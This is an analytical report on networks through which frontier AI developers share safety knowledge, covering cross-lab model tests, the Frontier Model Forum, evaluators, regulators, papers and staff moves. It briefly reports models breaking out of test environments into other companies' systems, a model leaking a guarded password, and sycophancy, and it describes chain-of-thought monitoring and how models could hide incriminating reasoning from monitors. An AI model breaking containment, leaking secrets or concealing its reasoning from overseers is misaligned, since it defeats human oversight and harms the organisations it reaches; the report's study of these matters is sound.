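Firms 1 to 3 are again strong, firms 4 to 7 are weak, and news loses half its value at each step. Suppose every firm publishes half of its news. A reader gets as much from published news as from the same news sent by a direct partner, but without the cost of a link. A link now carries only the unpublished half, so its value and every cost threshold halve.

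| Private links | Link cost if all news is private | Link cost if half is published |
|---|---|---|
| Every firm linked to every other | Below 0.5 | Below 0.25 |
| Every weak firm linked to all three strong firms | 0.5 to 1 | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| Hub-and-spoke | 1 to 2 | 0.5 to 1 |
| Strong firms linked to one another, weak firms alone | 2 to 2.5 | 1 to 1.25 |
| Strong firms in a chain, weak firms alone | 2.5 to 5 | 1.25 to 2.5 |

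At a link cost of 1.5, the hub-and-spoke network gives way to a chain of three strong firms. A strong firm would gain only 1 from a link with a weak firm, so it refuses. The two firms at the ends of the chain already get private news worth 1.25 from each other through the middle firm, and a direct link would add only another 1.25, which is also less than the link cost. The weak firms have no private links, but they still receive the published half.

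The next table compares what each firm keeps after link costs. The first column uses the hub-and-spoke network with a single gate.

| | All news private | Half published |
|---|---|---|
| Strong firm in the middle | 9 | 11 |
| Other strong firms, each | 11 | 11.25 |
| Weak firms, each | 4 | 4.5 |
| Number of links | 7 | 2 |

Every firm does better, largely because publication is free in this example and replaces five expensive links. Weak firms also no longer depend on a gate. But their gain is small, and it disappears if the published half is worth less than about 89% of what the example assumes. A report without its key evidence, or a warning without its method, could easily be worth less than that.

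The shape of the network also depends on how much firms publish. At the same link cost, the network stays hub-and-spoke if firms publish less than 25% of their news. Between 25% and 40%, the strong firms all link to one another and the weak firms have no links. Between 40% and 70%, the strong firms form a chain, and above 70% no private links remain.

Lower link costs would have the opposite effect, and safety links may have lower costs if rivalry accounts for part of the cost of a link. If a safety link cost 0.75 instead of 1.5, the hub-and-spoke network would return even with half of all news published. Predicting the shape of a safety network therefore requires knowing both the share of news that developers publish and the cost of their links, and neither is easy to measure.

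Publishing half the documents also doesn't mean publishing half the knowledge. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) criticises an earlier model of AI races for treating shared knowledge as a single quantity, when it consists of both evidence and a framework for interpreting it. The same criticism applies to this example. OpenAI's public post in July gave Anthropic enough information to find its own break-ins, whereas a rival that reads METR's redacted assessment learns that Anthropic has sped up but much less about how.

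## The channels that now link frontier developers

Any developer could read OpenAI's public post of July 2026 about its models' break-out, but findings that developers don't publish need a private channel. Some channels connect two companies directly, while others run through an industry forum, an outside evaluator or a government institute. Whether such a channel is a hub for safety knowledge depends partly on who participates and partly on whether participants hear anything from one another or only report to the centre.

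### Two companies test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's models. OpenAI (2025) described this as the first major exercise of its kind between two labs. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, which powered ChatGPT at the time, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. The companies published their results at the same time in late August.

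OpenAI and Anthropic gave each other little special access. All six models were already public, and OpenAI used Claude through a public API. But each company relaxed some of its models' safeguards that would have interfered with the tests, and a rival can't get that without an agreement.

OpenAI's results for the Claude models were mixed:

| What OpenAI tested | How the Claude models did |
|---|---|
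| Following the operator's instructions when a user contradicts them | Best of all the models, slightly ahead of o3 |
| Resisting jailbreaks | Worse than o3 and o4-mini |
| Avoiding made-up facts | Declined as many as 70% of questions, with low accuracy on the rest |
| Avoiding scheming, such as deceiving the people in charge | Sonnet 4 was among the best, with o3; Opus 4 did worse with reasoning switched on than off |

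The transcripts were probably more useful to Anthropic than the scores, because an engineer can use the transcript of a failure as a bug report. In one test, the operator's hidden instructions contained a password, and the user asked for a poem whose first letters spelled it out, adding that the password was not "mushroom." Opus 4 kept the secret and wrote a poem that spelled "mushroom." In another test, Opus 4 correctly identified an attempt to extract a password and concluded in its reasoning that it should return nothing, but then printed the password while explaining this decision.

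When Anthropic tested OpenAI's models, it found that o3 and o4-mini behaved about as well as its own, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*. It was more worried about misuse of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and it found some sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user, in every model except o3. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) includes o4-mini among the models more willing to help with misuse, for instance by giving detailed instructions for making drugs. No model appeared seriously misaligned.

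OpenAI was already working on most of the weaknesses that Anthropic found. It seems to have learned more from the design of Anthropic's tests, which covered whistleblowing and "bizarre behavior" as well as more familiar risks. The scores are hard to compare across companies. For the test of conflicting instructions, OpenAI's staff developed the attacks against OpenAI's own models and then replayed them unchanged on Claude, so Claude may have done well partly because the attacks were designed for different models.

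Among six developers, this exercise is one link out of a possible 15. But the companies published what they learned, so Google or Meta could read nearly everything the partners had shared. The partners' only advantage was probably that they saw the results earlier and could ask each other questions. According to its *Alignment Science Blog*, Anthropic later released Petri, an open-source tool in which AI agents build test environments for other models. Any developer can use it without an agreement.

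OpenAI and Anthropic discussed another round of testing each other's AI but didn't go through with it. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported the talks in September 2026. According to Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, the companies dropped the deal after it had reached the contracts stage. The members of the Frontier Model Forum were still using their voluntary agreement nearly a year after signing it, so Ehsan goes too far in describing a structural trap that no voluntary safety agreement can escape. But a link between two companies is fragile, since either can end it alone.

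Whether the 2025 exercise still counts as a link depends on how long a link lasts. Tomasello and colleagues assumed that an R&D alliance lasts three years. Under that assumption, this link would stay in the graph until 2028, even though the partners failed to renew it. They still cooperate occasionally, as in their joint statement on cryptography in December 2026.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Its mandate included setting up secure ways for companies and governments to share information about AI risks. According to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, all its members signed an agreement to share such information in March 2025, after their experts and lawyers had spent a year defining its scope and legal protections. The lawyers'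 concerns included antitrust law.

The agreement covers three categories of information:

- **Vulnerabilities:** ways to get past a model's safeguards or corrupt it, such as jailbreaks and data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful material in a model's training data.
- **Threats:** attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it, including who the attackers may be and how they operate.
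- **Capabilities of concern:** abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

The last category allows members to share some test results, such as a finding that a new model can help with a dangerous step in making a weapon. Research methods and incidents have no category of their own, though an incident often reveals a vulnerability or a capability. The agreement is also meant only for risks to national security and public safety, so a finding about sycophancy, which OpenAI and Anthropic tested for in 2025, would probably fall outside it.

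Members of the Forum can share knowledge that would be too dangerous to publish, because only other members receive it. But each member decides what to send, so a company can receive information without contributing much.

Even before the agreement, when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on attackers, the Forum helped notify researchers at other member companies. Without such notice, an engineer who needs a published finding may not see it for weeks.

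In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared information in all three categories, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test datasets for biology and cybersecurity requests that have both harmless and dangerous uses. Research methods therefore pass through the Forum, even though none of the three categories covers them.

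This is the best public evidence that private safety knowledge passes among several frontier developers. But it comes from the Forum itself and includes no count of the items shared, no breakdown by company and no case in which a warning prevented harm. The whole exchange could depend on one or two generous members. Galeotti and Goyal's model suggests a similar pattern, in which a few members gather most of the information and the rest rely on them.

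The incidents of 2026 also suggest that warnings don't always come through the Forum first. Anthropic and OpenAI were both members, and the agreement covers offensive cyber capabilities, yet it was OpenAI's public post that prompted Anthropic to search its records.

News reports in April 2026 described members also using the Forum to share information about distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of another developer's model. This is partly a safety matter, because the copied model may lack the original's safeguards. The copy also competes with the original, so members have a commercial reason to help one another against copying by outsiders, a reason they lack for sharing most safety findings. This use of the Forum is closer to an ordinary R&D alliance and is weaker evidence of how willing rivals are to share safety knowledge.

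The Forum plans to extend the exchange. Its February report proposes a pilot with non-members, "starting with other frontier AI companies", and further channels to governments. The Forum also plans to share tools that are too sensitive to publish. A company in the pilot would depend less on what members choose to make public, but it might still receive less than a full member.

### The planned Standards Authority

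Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are also planning a new body, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a US organisation, funded mostly by the industry, to test the most powerful AI systems before public release. OpenAI confirmed in September that it was working with the other two companies on the idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The body would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves.

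The companies first wanted a body with federal oversight. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that a draft executive order for such a body stalled because it lacked support within the Trump administration. The fullest public account of the new plan, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李), adds that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had publicly opposed new regulation. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government went further.

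Under the plan, the Authority would support outside testing of models before release and certify auditors. It would also write rules for reporting safety and security incidents and specify how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary promises. In September, the working group hadn't decided whether the Authority would test models itself, and the Authority's enforcement powers were also unclear. The companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. As of early December, they hadn't announced a launch.

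Most of these functions would send information to the Authority, but little in the plan would send it on to other developers. An incident rule could require OpenAI to report a break-out to the Authority without requiring the Authority to warn Google. Common standards would pass on some knowledge indirectly. If the Authority learned from several reports that test environments often leak, it could require better isolation without revealing whose environment had failed. But writing a standard takes time, and other developers would need a warning within days of an incident like the ones in July.

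李 says Meta and many developers of open models will probably fall outside the first round of assessments, although the Authority could include them later if their models become capable enough. The Authority had not settled its membership rules. Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, has accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to who would write them.

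Gomez has a point, because firms that write a standard can choose one that suits their own methods and is expensive for others to meet. But outsiders miss out on less knowledge here than in the Forum, because they could read a published standard even if they had no say in it, whereas non-members can't read the Forum's collection of jailbreaks.

The plan's candidates for scientific adviser included people from other possible hubs, such as Beth Barnes, who founded the evaluator METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advises the US government's testing centre. The working group hadn't yet approached everyone on its list, so the job may go to someone else. Appointing either of them would give the Authority an informal connection to another organisation that already has inside knowledge of several developers.

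### Outside evaluators and auditors

Evaluators see far more of a developer's private work than its rivals do. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that a team from METR had begun receiving access similar to an employee's. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. It was in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face, whose systems OpenAI's models had broken into that summer.

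Anthropic wants evaluators to understand its systems about as well as the company does. Its reason is that the public can't see some safety-relevant information because it could help attackers or competitors, but an evaluator can examine it and publish a conclusion.

In October 2025, METR published a review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, and a summary of METR's advice to OpenAI on safety experiments with the open model gpt-oss, according to METR's website. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all took part in METR's exercise of early 2026. On a map of contracts, METR is therefore a hub connected to at least four developers. OpenAI has also worked with Apollo Research, an evaluator that specialises in tests for deception and scheming.

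A map of contracts exaggerates how much knowledge passes between the developers. METR can't simply tell OpenAI what it has learned inside Anthropic. Both companies have sought significant control over what evaluators publish because they fear for their trade secrets, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026). A developer with that control decides how much of its knowledge an evaluator can pass on. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) also reports doubts about evaluators' independence and the maturity of their science.

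Evaluators can still pass some knowledge to other developers without breaching confidentiality. An evaluator that has found a flaw in one company's test design will look for the same flaw at the next company. METR's work at Anthropic could have improved its advice to OpenAI on gpt-oss, even if METR revealed nothing about Anthropic's models. METR also publishes comparisons of the developers' safety policies. Evaluators therefore seem better at spreading methods than test results or news of incidents.

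More companies will soon have an evaluator. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the six companies behind the White House accord of September 2026 have agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31. They also agreed to form internal safety teams and announce a timetable for technical controls by that date. Minimum internal standards are due by January 31, and each company aims to have an independent board committee meet by then to review its compliance. The promises are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The Standards Authority may also be set up too late to certify the first auditors.

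The effect on the graph depends on whom the companies hire, and the accord lets them share one auditor or hire six different ones. If all six choose the same auditor, it becomes the centre of a star with a centralisation of 1. If they choose six different auditors, the graph splits into six separate pairs with a centralisation of 0, and no auditor can compare two companies.

Even a shared auditor might not pass anything on to rival companies. According to *Read the deal* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), Zuckerberg said the companies' boards would review the auditors' reports. Information would then go from a company to its auditor and back to that company's board, without reaching a rival.

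### Government institutes

The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AI Security Institute both test frontier models. In August 2024, CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before release. After the 2025 exercise, OpenAI suggested that shared tools and standards would make such tests easier to run, and that CAISI and the UK institute were well placed to help.

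An institute can receive information that a company wouldn't give to a rival, and unlike an evaluator it can have access to state secrets. Having both is valuable for biological and cyber threats, but it also makes an institute less free to pass information on. A developer that submits a model can learn what testers found in it, while its rivals normally learn only what the institute publishes. Like METR, the institute might use a failure it finds at one company to improve its tests of another.

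Resources also limit CAISI. Some members of the group planning the Standards Authority think CAISI has too few to keep up with the testing that frontier models need, and they want the Authority to add its own tests. As of September, the group hadn't decided how the two bodies would divide the work. If both tested the same models, a developer would have to report twice, but the failure of one hub would do less damage.

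Three bills in Congress would make the government's position much stronger, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. They would produce different networks:

- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before use. The government would be the centre of a star.
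- The MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts would rely on independent verification organisations. Each developer would deal with a verifier and the verifiers with the regulator, so knowledge from one developer might have to pass through three bodies to reach another.

The SAFE AI Act would collect more information in one place, with less lost in transmission, but it would also make everyone more dependent on one agency's willingness to share. None of the bills had become law by early December 2026, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues say that MONITOR, by requiring approval before release, would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. If so, the government already knows more about unreleased models than any single developer does.

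### Drawing the graph

Six developers in one forum score 0 for centralisation if an analyst links every pair of members, and 1 if the analyst draws the forum as a node linked to each member. That choice should depend on what the members receive. Links between members describe the channel well if each one hears what the others know, but if they only report to the centre, those links would represent exchanges that never happen.

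| Channel | What a participant privately receives from the others | Better coding |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI–Anthropic tests, 2025 | The partner's findings, shortly before publication | One link between the two companies |
| Frontier Model Forum | Vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities that members choose to share | Links between all members |
| Standards Authority, as planned | Probably nothing specific to another company | A node of its own |
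| Outside evaluators and auditors | Better advice, but no confidential findings | A node for each evaluator |
| Government institutes | Possibly better tests or warnings | A node for each institute |

The Forum is the hardest to classify. Its members receive one another's information, which is a reason to represent it as links between them. But its staff also run the legal and technical system that makes the exchange possible. If that system failed, 15 links might disappear at once, which couldn't happen if the links were independent. Links between members better show who receives whose information, but the members' shared dependence on the Forum is easier to see with a central node.

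Outsiders complicate the scores further. Take the Forum's six members, xAI and three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, and suppose the Forum is their only channel:

| | Links between members | Forum as a node |
|---|---|---|
| Six members, outsiders ignored | 0 | 1 |
| Six members and four outsiders | 0.28 | 0.60 |
| The same, after xAI joins | 0.25 | 0.70 |

When xAI joins, centralisation rises if the Forum is drawn as a node and falls if its members are linked directly to each other. A report that safety sharing had become "more centralised" could therefore reflect only the choice to draw the Forum as a node. With direct links between members, the network in the second row is a dominant group, the shape Goyal and Joshi predict when alliances are expensive. This is weak support for their model, because any exclusive club looks like a dominant group once an analyst links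 all its members.

The choice of coding matters even more for wider groupings, such as the Open Secure AI Alliance. If an analyst linked every pair in a group of 30 organisations, the resulting 435 links would far outnumber the few channels known to carry private knowledge. Coding a wide alliance as a single node is safer unless its members regularly receive one another's findings.

### Too few firms for a statistical test

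Researchers who study alliance networks test whether a few firms have far more partners than chance would produce. Tomasello and colleagues could test this across thousands of firms, and they counted a firm as a hub only if it had more than 20 partners. That threshold can't work in a network of six companies, where each can have at most five partners.

Chance also produces hubs easily in a network this small. Suppose a coin toss decides whether each of the 15 possible links among six firms exists. In 5,319 of the 32,768 equally likely networks, or about 16%, at least one firm is linked to all the others. Finding that one firm had made deals with every rival would therefore be poor evidence, on its own, of preferential attachment or any other process.

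The scores are also unstable, because a single deal can change them sharply without any general change in the industry. If the 2025 tests were the only link among six developers, centralisation would be 0.2. A second deal between Anthropic and Google would raise it to 0.4, while one between Google and Meta would instead lower it to 0.1.

The links also don't arise independently. The Forum's agreement created all 15 links among its members at once, so counting them as 15 separate decisions would greatly overstate the evidence. Skewness or Hill estimates for this network would mostly reflect such coding choices. With so few companies, it is more informative to examine what passed through each channel.

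### Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers

Meta belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, took part in METR's exercise in early 2026 and signed the White House accord, so it has private access to other members' warnings and shares at least one evaluator with its main rivals. But it isn't among the companies founding the Standards Authority. If the Authority became the main place for reporting incidents and Meta stayed outside, Meta would keep its Forum links but could lose influence over how the others test and report.

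xAI is further from the centre. It wasn't a member of the Forum when the others signed their agreement in 2025, and it isn't a founder of the Standards Authority. The White House accord gives it an auditor, whose connections will depend on its other clients, and no right to hear from other developers. Duball reports that the accord was announced without any means of enforcement. The Forum's pilot with other frontier companies would be the most direct way in, because xAI would then receive private information without waiting for the members to publish it.

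xAI resembles a firm that the core has left out in Persitz's model, but his explanation may not apply. In the model, strong firms reject weak ones because the weak firms have too little to offer, but a developer with a large user base has plenty of jailbreaks and attacks to report. xAI may instead have chosen not to join.

The Chinese developers have no known private link to any of these American channels. Rugaber and colleagues report that the US and Chinese governments agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. A warning from DeepSeek could in principle reach OpenAI through the two governments, a path of three links. Either government could stop it, and Trump said within days of the agreement that he hadn't wanted to do anything with China because the United States was ahead.

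Public knowledge is easier to exchange. Chinese developers can read American system cards, and anyone can download and test the models that DeepSeek releases openly. CAISI tested them on its own servers in 2025. Such tests can reveal weaknesses in a released model, but not an accident inside the company or a danger that its staff noticed and never reported.

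## What publications and staff moves reveal

Safety knowledge also reaches rivals without any agreement between companies. Researchers publish papers, sometimes with co-authors at a competitor, and they change jobs. Publications and job changes leave public traces, so outsiders can check whether knowledge shared this way also passes through a few hubs.

### Who publishes

The most useful count of safety papers by company is in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). It includes papers that could plausibly help prevent large-scale harm from misused or misaligned models, but excludes model cards and papers on hallucinations. Zach Stein-Perlman of the website AI Lab Watch compiled the list up to July 2025. The Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, extended it to the end of May 2026.

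| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Jan–May 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 | 46 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 28 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Alibaba | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

The list has no papers from xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI account for 114 of the 127 papers, or about 90%. That resembles the outcome in Galeotti and Goyal's model, where a few members gather information and the rest only use it. But publishing a lot makes a company a source, not a hub between other companies, because a company such as xAI can read an Anthropic paper directly.

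A broader definition of safety changes the ranking. ETO, a Georgetown University project that tracks research, credits Alibaba with 125 AI safety articles from 2019 to 2024 and Meta with 124. Its ten most productive companies include Baidu, with 76 articles, but not Anthropic or OpenAI. Carnegie Mellon University published 646, more than any company. The three developers therefore dominate only in research on extreme risks, at least by number of papers.

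*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared five companies with six American universities, using 1,178 papers from January 2020 to March 2025. It defined safety research broadly, to include work on reliability. The companies wrote about a third of the papers, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for this work than any of the universities.

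Developers' publications are also a skewed sample of what they know. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) sorted 80 papers that Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 31 concerned better ways to train models on human feedback, and 19 concerned mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. They point out that interpretability is fairly safe to publish, whereas some work on resisting attacks would show attackers what they have to defeat. Other findings stay private because nobody wants to write the paper. The literature therefore probably covers research methods much better than vulnerabilities or failed experiments.

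### A paper by 24 people at rival companies

None of these sources counts the papers that rival laboratories wrote together, and a count by company can easily omit them. Delaney and colleagues included a paper if a company had posted it on its website or employed its first author. A paper led by an outsider could have co-authors at all three companies and still be left out.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) examines the text in which a reasoning model works through a problem before it answers. A second AI system can read this chain of thought and flag signs that the model intends to misbehave. Models that plan to cheat on a task often write so openly, with phrases such as "Let's hack". Korbak and colleagues warn that developers could lose this advantage if training rewards reasoning that looks harmless, since a model may then learn to leave out the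 incriminating parts, or if they adopt new architectures that let models reason without words.

The paper has 41 authors, of whom 11 worked at Google DeepMind, six at OpenAI, five at Anthropic, and one each at Meta and Amazon. The two lead authors worked outside the developers, Tomek Korbak at the UK AI Security Institute and Mikita Balesni at Apollo Research.

An analyst who linked every pair of co-authors would get 196 links between people at rival developers from this one paper. At the company level, the paper would connect every member of the Frontier Model Forum except Microsoft. Large consortia inflate alliance networks in the same way, but consortium members have at least agreed to do research together. This position paper reports no new experiments and states that its views are those of the individual authors, not necessarily of their employers.

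The paper shows that senior researchers at five competitors could agree on a danger and on what to do about it. Its argument rests on published studies, so it doesn't show that any of them revealed an unpublished result, though private experience may still have shaped the argument. A researcher who had seen a training method spoil a model's chain of thought could support the warning without describing the experiment. Colleagues at other companies would then know what to avoid, but not how strong the evidence was.

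The recommendations may spread more knowledge than the collaboration did. Korbak and colleagues ask developers to devise tests of whether a model's chain of thought is monitorable enough, and to publish the results in system cards. They also suggest that developers document any decision to release a model with an unmonitorable architecture. This would be a real concession, since architectures are product secrets that rivals want.

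### Co-authors as bridges

One paper can't show whether collaboration in general depends on a few people. The closest measurement is *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025), which maps co-authorship between the AI safety and AI ethics research communities. The study sorts authors by field, not employer, so it doesn't measure collaboration between companies and applies to frontier developers only by analogy.

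Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They used a keyword search and then a language model to narrow these to 6,442 papers on safety or ethics. They classified each author as safety, ethics or mixed from the keywords in the author's papers, and kept the 4,564 authors with at least two papers. They linked any two authors who had written a paper together, and treated the link as shorter the more papers the two shared.

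The top 1% of authors, about 46 people, were on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety authors and ethics authors. To see whether that was unusual, the researchers compared the network with two kinds of artificial network. In one, they kept every link and shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" among the authors. In the other, they kept each author's number of co-authors but rewired the links at random.

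| Share of paths that run through | Real network | Shuffled labels | Rewired links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| Top 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| Top 1%, after removing 100 authors | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Top 5%, after removing 100 authors | 81.8% | 77.5% | 44.2% |

The divide between safety and ethics explains little of the concentration. Unequal numbers of co-authors alone would put 38.3% of the paths through the top 1%. The way the links are arranged raises this to 52.9%. The division into two fields adds only five more points, though that difference is statistically significant.

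The fall from 58.0% to zero is doubtful evidence for Roytburg and Miller's view that the exchange between the fields is extremely fragile, because both artificial networks also showed zeros. They removed the 100 authors with the most co-authors, which probably took out the whole top 1%, and removed authors can't be on any of the remaining paths. The fields were still connected afterwards, and most of the remaining paths ran through well-connected authors further down the list, which is why the top 5% still had 81.8%.

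The gap between the fields is also narrower than the paper's title suggests. About 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs are within five links of each other, compared with 21.5% when the labels are shuffled and 15.0% of pairs within ethics. An ethics researcher is therefore slightly more likely to be within five links of a given safety researcher than of another ethics researcher.

For developers, the shuffled labels are the most useful part. They imply that two groups picked at random from this network would also depend on about 46 people for half of their shortest paths. Employees of two companies could depend on even fewer, since colleagues mostly write with one another. Repeating the analysis with employers as labels could test this, but it would still miss a lot because the data exclude company reports and preprints such as the chain-of-thought paper.

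A graph of companies can completely hide this kind of dependence. Suppose three developers each have ten safety researchers who write only with colleagues, except for one at each company who has also written with the same outside mentor. All 300 pairs of researchers at different companies then depend on that mentor for their connection. If an analyst replaces the mentor with direct links between the companies, the network is complete and its centralisation is 0.

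### What staff take with them

Researchers who change jobs can take unpublished knowledge with them. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports figures from Zeki Data, a British company that used public information to track 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. Of those who left Google DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. In June, John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-folding system AlphaFold, left Google DeepMind for Anthropic, and Noam Shazeer, who co-led its Gemini models, left for OpenAI.

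A move differs from an alliance because knowledge travels in one direction. When a DeepMind researcher joins Anthropic, Anthropic learns something about DeepMind, but DeepMind need not learn anything in return. The balance between hiring and departures therefore matters:

| | Hires per departure | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 22 | 2025 |
| OpenAI | 5.7 | 2025 |
| Meta | 3 | 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | about 2 | Third quarter of 2026 |

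Staff moves carry knowledge out of a company only when people leave it. Anthropic loses few people relative to the number it hires, so it may pass on less knowledge this way than its position as a hub on a map of staff moves would suggest. Google DeepMind is closer to a source for the other developers. However, the ratios of hires to departures don't show how many people left, and a company growing as fast as Anthropic could have a high ratio and still lose a fair number. The ratios also cover research and engineering staff in general, and safety researchers may move differently.

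Jan Leike co-led OpenAI's work on controlling AI systems smarter than people. He joined Anthropic in 2024 after criticising OpenAI for favouring "shiny products" over safety, according to Fortune (2025). If safety researchers prefer the employer they consider most careful, their knowledge will concentrate there and be scarcest at the developers that need it most.

In a 2003 study of semiconductor engineers who changed employers, Jaeyong Song, Paul Almeida and Geraldine Wu used patent citations to trace what the new employer had learned from the old one. The new employer was more likely to gain knowledge when the engineer's expertise was far from its own, and when the engineer worked outside its main technologies. By that logic, an experienced safety researcher would bring more new knowledge to xAI, which has no papers on the Future of Life Institute's list, than to Anthropic, which has the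 most. But patents record only what a firm chose to make public, so they are a poor guide to any secrets the engineers took with them.

Employers can also delay these moves. Fortune reports that Google DeepMind uses non-compete clauses that keep some researchers from joining rivals for six to 12 months. The delay matters more for knowledge of jailbreaks than for research methods, because a method is still useful after a year, while a jailbreak may have stopped working long before then.

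### Fellowships and non-profits

Some organisations work with several developers at once without testing their models. One is MATS, a fellowship programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors for about three months. The Future of Life Institute lists one group of MATS mentors from Anthropic, another from Google DeepMind, and a "MegaStream" with mentors from both Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic also runs its own four-month fellowship. The Institute found no formal mentorship programme at Meta, xAI, Mistral or the Chinese developers.

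MATS is a third-party hub with links to the three developers that publish the most. A mentor can tell a fellow which questions are worth asking and which approaches have already failed, and the fellow may later take that advice to a different company. Test results and details of incidents are less likely to spread this way. Outside researchers usually get about $1,000 in credits for Anthropic's standard models, while the company reserves deeper access for very few testing partners.

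Advice on safety policy has similar hubs. GovAI, a non-profit that studies AI governance, receives requests for expert input from AI companies writing their safety and security policies. It can apply what it learns from one company's difficulties to the next company's draft, much as an evaluator can reuse a test.

The Future of Life Institute is itself an unusual hub for safety knowledge. Its 2026 index draws on a questionnaire about matters such as outside testing and the internal use of new models, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered. Any competitor can now read in the published report, for instance, that Z.ai keeps records of its staff's exchanges with its models for at least 30 days. Because Z.ai is Chinese, the index also shares information from China, which the Frontier Model Forum's agreement does not. But developers know that the Institute will publish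 and grade their answers, so they have little reason to tell it anything embarrassing.

These organisations and a few well-connected researchers make a company hub less necessary for spreading research methods. A developer that wants to learn how to monitor a chain of thought can read the papers, hire an author or take on a former fellow, and no single rival can block all three. But a hub made of individuals is vulnerable because their employers can remove them.

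Korbak, Balesni and Jasmine Wang, another author of the chain-of-thought paper, later joined OpenAI, which fired all three in October 2026. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that OpenAI said they had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns". The researchers dispute this. Balesni had been working across companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable, and their letter says he removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Korbak said OpenAI had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident.

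Outsiders can't tell from these accounts who is right. Either way, two of the people fired had worked on links between OpenAI and other organisations, and their former colleagues now have reason to be careful about what they tell outsiders. The three researchers said they feared this would happen. Such caution would hardly affect published methods, but it would discourage informal warnings about a new vulnerability or a recent accident. Papers and job changes are too slow for such news, which still needs a public post or a private channel that the employer has approved.

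## Why alliance networks grow and break up

A private channel helps only while companies keep using it, and past R&D alliances show that companies can stop. *Fragile, yet resilient* (2020) follows more than 14,500 firms in six industries. Their alliance networks grew steadily from 1984 to 1995 and then shrank until 2009, even though firms kept forming new alliances. Researchers disagree about the cause, which matters for predicting how long safety channels among AI developers might last.

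### Bridges that make partners alike

Gulati, Sytch and Tatarynowicz (2012), in *The Rise and Fall of Small Worlds*, argue that alliance networks decline because they succeed in spreading knowledge. Firms tend to ally with their partners' partners, since the shared partner can vouch for both sides, and this creates tight clusters. Some firms also form bridging ties, which are alliances with firms in other clusters, to gain knowledge their own cluster lacks. These ties turn the network into a small world, with tight clusters and short paths between them. But as knowledge spreads through the bridging ties, firms in different clusters gradually come to know the same things. A new bridging tie then brings in less new knowledge, yet it is still riskier than an alliance with a familiar partner. Firms form fewer bridging ties, old ones lapse, and the paths between clusters get longer.

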